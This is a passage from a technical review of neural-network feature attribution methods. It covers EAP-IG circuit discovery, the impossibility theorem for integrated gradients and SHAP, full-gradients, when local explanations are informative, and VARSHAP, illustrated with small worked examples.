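Later methods have mostly built on EAP-IG instead of replacing it. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a competition in which three teams tried to improve on the benchmark's results. One team averaged the scores from the single slope, both integrated versions and a method that learns which connections to cut. The results were judged on how well a circuit performs the task, with higher values being better. For the names task on GPT-2 small, averaging achieved 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG and 2.30 for real patching.

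Another team noticed that a connection's EAP-IG score can be positive for some examples of a task and negative for others. It kept only connections whose sign was consistent across repeated samples of the data. Its full method also changed how it assembled the circuit, and in most cases the resulting circuit was as close to the full model as EAP-IG's or slightly closer. On multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, however, the distance from the full model rose from 0.14 to 0.45.

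By 2026 EAP-IG had become a routine tool. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses it to find the components that make language models overstate their confidence in their answers, and *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses it to decide which parts of a model to edit when changing a fact it has learned. *MINAR* (2026) adapts it to networks that process graphs. All three estimate the effect of changing a component because testing each connection separately would take too long. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that methods which learn what to cut usually find smaller circuits.

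In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid corrupted prompts, because different choices of these prompts can lead to different circuits for the same task. They start from several paraphrases of each prompt and calculate the gradient of the model's error with respect to its weights. They then look for patterns in these gradients that persist across paraphrases, and rank components by their share in those patterns. On 12 tasks with GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the method matched or outperformed EAP-IG and related methods. Its ten highest-ranked attention heads for the names task all belonged to the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand.

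Zhang and colleagues compared the rankings with a deletion test. They replaced the top components' activities with those from corrupted prompts and measured how quickly the model's performance changed. The method needs no corrupted prompts to find a circuit, but Zhang and colleagues still used them to show that it works.

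## What completeness and linearity cannot guarantee

People who read an attribution often want to know what would happen if a feature changed slightly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that integrated gradients and SHAP can be no better than random guessing at predicting this. Even if income contributed 5 points to an applicant's score, a little more income might not raise the score further.

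Three models with a single feature illustrate the problem. The baseline is 0 and the explained input is 10:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 10 | Attribution | Slope at 10 | Output at 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x / 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| The smaller of x and 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| The smaller of x and 15 − x | 0 | 5 | 5 | −1 | 4 |

With one feature, completeness alone determines the attribution, so every complete method gives 5 in all three rows. But raising x from 10 to 11 raises the first model's output, leaves the second's unchanged and lowers the third's.

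Models that behave identically near the input can also get different attributions. Suppose a fourth model falls steadily from 10 to 4.5 as x goes from 0 to 9, and equals x / 2 from 9 upwards. It matches the first model near the input, but its attribution is 5 − 10 = −5.

### The theorem

The result needs four conditions:

1. The method satisfies completeness.
2. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.
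3. Every feature's baseline value lies outside the neighbourhood of the input that the question is about.
4. The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave one way near the input and another way further off. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

The second condition is the form of linearity the proof needs. It follows from ordinary linearity and the dummy axiom, but not from linearity alone. For example, a method could take the model's slope for x1 at the explained input, add it to x1's integrated gradients attribution, and subtract it from x2's. This method is complete and linear, but for a model that uses only x1, the attribution for x2 reveals the local slope exactly.

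The conclusion applies to using the attribution to answer a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near the input, such as "Does the output rise with income here?" Sensitivity is the probability of answering yes when the truth is yes, and specificity is the probability of answering no when the truth is no, each taken for the least favourable model in the class. Under the four conditions, their sum is at most 1, which tossing a coin achieves without the attribution.

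The proof works by changing a model far from the input. For the model x1 × x2 at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley both attribute 0.5 to each feature. Adding 20 × ReLU(0.5 − x1), which is 10 when x1 is 0 and 0 once x1 reaches 0.5, lowers the attribution for x1 by 10, to −9.5, although the model is unchanged near the input. Subtracting 20 × ReLU(0.5 − x2) as well raises the attribution for x2 to 10.5 and returns the baseline output to 0, so the outputs at both the baseline and the input match those of the original model.

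Corrections of this kind can give any model any attribution without changing its behaviour near the input. We can therefore give the same attributions to two models, one for which the true answer is yes and one for which it is no. Anyone who sees only the attributions must answer yes with the same probability p for both models. They are then right about the first with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p, and these probabilities sum to 1.

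The theorem describes the worst case and does not mean that attributions for real models are random. It limits what a reader can infer from the attributions, but it does not show that the axioms conflict, since integrated gradients satisfies all of them. Sarpong and Commey mistakenly summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different conflict between requirements. When features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on equally good models that rank the features differently, whereas the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies even when there is only one model to explain.

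### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues apply their result to three common uses of attributions. The first is describing how a model behaves near an input. The second is finding spurious features, which the model relies on but shouldn't, such as a hospital's logo on a scan. The third is recourse, or telling people what they could change to get a different decision.

For all three, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. They found that this simple approach can outperform more complex attribution methods. In the opening example, one run at x = 11 is enough to distinguish the three models. One more run of the lender's model would likewise show a rejected applicant whether another $5,000 of income would be enough.

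Broader questions take more model runs. One such question is whether raising income ever lowers the score for applicants similar to this one. If it does for at least 5% of them, 59 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding a case. Each check takes two runs, one before the increase and one after. Searching combinations of changes is slower. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 1,350 ways to change up to three of them. This is feasible for most models, but the number grows quickly as more features can change.

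Direct queries also require knowing what to ask. A developer who suspects that a network relies on a hospital logo can cover the logo and run the network again, but one without that suspicion may need a heatmap to notice the logo. The theorem does not rule out this exploratory use, because the developer can then test whatever the heatmap highlights.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose measuring an explanation's value by how much it improves performance on a specified decision task. They distinguish the best improvement any user could achieve from the improvement people actually make when shown the explanation. By the first measure, the attribution of 5 in the opening example has no value to someone who already knows the outputs at 0 and 10, because it is just the difference between those outputs.

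### Local slopes against totals

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, found a related conflict in piecewise-linear models, which include ReLU networks. Such a model divides the input space into regions and uses a linear formula in each. They argue that an attribution should depend only on the formula for the region that contains the input, a property they call weak dependence. The plain gradient has this property because the slopes are constant within a region.

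They prove that weak dependence is in general incompatible with completeness, even in a looser form that only requires the output to be calculable from the attributions and the input. They argue by counting parameters. A linear formula with d features has d slopes and a constant, so it takes d + 1 numbers to describe, while an attribution has only d. Different formulas must therefore share an attribution, and one cannot recover the output of both from it. This argument also requires the attributions to vary continuously with the parameters, because otherwise a contrived code could pack two numbers into one.

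Their example is the function that Yang and colleagues later used to argue for nearby baselines. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x1 more credit than x2 at (4, 4), equal credit at (2, 2) and less credit at (1.5, 1.5). Yet near all three points the function equals 3 × x1 + x2, so x1 has the steeper slope at each of them.

The conflict disappears if the baseline and the input lie in the same linear region, or if the network has no biases (the constants added to its weighted sums). Doubling the input of a ReLU network without biases doubles its output, so the slopes stay the same along any line from zero. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline then equals gradient times input. Most practical networks have biases, and Srinivas and Fleuret observed that the implicit ones, which come from components such as normalisation layers, are often much larger than the explicit ones.

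Their solution, called full-gradients, gives credit to the biases as well as to the features. For a ReLU network, the output is exactly

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σₖ bₖ × ∂f/∂bₖ

where bₖ is the k-th bias. The terms in this sum add up to the output, and their slopes depend only on the region around the input. In the saturation example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the output at x = 2 is 1. Full-gradients gives 0 to x, 1 to the first constant and 0 to the second.

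This describes the local formula correctly, since the output no longer changes with x. But giving credit to a constant doesn't explain to a user why the output is higher at 2 than at 0. For images, Srinivas and Fleuret combine all the terms into one heatmap, FullGrad. They acknowledge that the heatmap cannot have both properties, because it again has only one number per pixel.

### How simple does a model have to be?

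Trained models may be less erratic than the functions in these proofs. Bilodeau and colleagues concede that the structure a network acquires in training might make attributions more useful in practice than the worst case suggests.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that for nearly linear models, whose slopes change little, attributions that satisfy completeness, linearity and a sensitivity axiom stay close to gradient times input. A limit on how much the slope can change also helps in the opening example. An attribution of 5 over a distance of 10 means that the slope averages 0.5. If the slope can change by at most K per unit of x, the slope at the input is within 5K of this average, so it must be positive if K is below 0.1.

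Limiting the steepness of the slopes is not enough. In the opening table, no slope is steeper than 1, but the third model's slope switches suddenly from 1 to −1. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, also argue that misleading SHAP values occur beyond artificial classifiers and persist in models whose outputs cannot change arbitrarily fast.

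Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study how simple a model has to be for such explanations to be informative. They imagine a user who knows the type of model, such as a decision tree, and has seen its prediction. An explanation is informative if it lets the user rule out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs.

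| Method | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Functions with limited slopes that change at a limited rate; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP with marginal removal | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees with a fixed maximum depth |

The proofs again rely on changing a function at points that don't affect the explanation. SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the explained input. A deep enough tree can put any finite sample of other points into tiny regions that contain no points sharing a feature value with that input, and so give the sample any predictions without changing the SHAP values. A tree of limited depth has too few regions to do this. The same reasoning applies to integrated gradients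 on differentiable functions with two or more features, because the method uses slopes along a single line, which random inputs almost never fall on.

Even when a model is a sum of one-feature functions and SHAP correctly returns each function's value minus its average, the SHAP values at one input don't reveal how the model behaves at other inputs if the functions are deep trees. If a function can jump anywhere between incomes of $40,000 and $41,000, its value at $41,000 can't be inferred from its value at $40,000. Collecting explanations for any finite number of inputs doesn't solve this problem.

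Günther and colleagues also show that SHAP can be uninformative for quite simple functions if two features are always equal in the data. The reason is the same as in the earlier example of the two thermometers.

Small irregularities can matter too. Günther and colleagues show that gradients are informative for linear functions but become uninformative if the functions can have tiny wiggles. Integrated gradients has the same weakness. Take the model

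f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 + 0.01 × sin(1000 × (x1 − x2))

with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Its output never differs from x1 + x2 by more than 0.01. But along the diagonal, its slopes are 11 and −9, so integrated gradients attributes 11 to x1 and −9 to x2. Baseline Shapley gives about 1.01 and 0.99, because it uses only outputs, and a wiggle of at most 0.01 cannot change any of its attributions by more than 0.02. Completeness does not help here, since both pairs add up to 2.

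The framework sets a high standard because the user must be able to exclude a pattern of predictions with certainty. In practice, a user may reasonably believe that a model is unlikely to reverse direction suddenly just beyond the explained input. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic reasoning for future work. They still accept explanations as rough guides for exploring data and debugging code. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest giving the recipient information about the model's complexity along with the explanation.

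Querying the model directly does not avoid this result. If the model can be arbitrarily complex, finding one altered application that the lender would accept also gives no information about other applications. It does show that the lender would accept that particular application, which may be all the applicant needs.

### A comparison or a local question

Another reply is that the attribution of 5 is meant to measure how much higher the output is at 10 than at 0, not the slope, and that it is correct for all three models in the opening table. Sarpong and Commey take this view when they say that attributions with different baselines are answers to different comparison questions. This is a good defense of the methods, because it would be unfair to fault integrated gradients for not measuring a slope when the plain gradient already does.

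It is a weaker defence of how people use attributions. Günther and colleagues give the example of a doctor who reads a SHAP explanation as a guide to what would happen to a patient if someone acted on the highlighted feature. The doctor is then making a claim about the model's output for a different input, and usually about the patient as well. Similarly, a lender that lists income as a reason for rejection invites the applicant to think that earning more would help.

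*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the method to answer local questions. It keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the model's output with the variance of that output under small random changes around the explained input. The value of a feature set S is the variance that remains when the features in S keep their actual values and the others vary slightly. A feature matters if fixing its value makes the output vary less. The attributions add up to minus the total local variance, not to the difference from a baseline, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to them.

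The method can therefore distinguish a model that is flat near the input from one that is steep there, regardless of how either model behaves far away. But its attributions don't show whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. For a linear model with independent changes to the features, Gajewski and colleagues show that each attribution is minus the squared coefficient times the variance of the feature's random changes. Squaring removes the sign, so slopes of 1 and −1 get the same attribution. An applicant who wants to know whether more income would help still has to look at the slope or rerun the model with a higher income.
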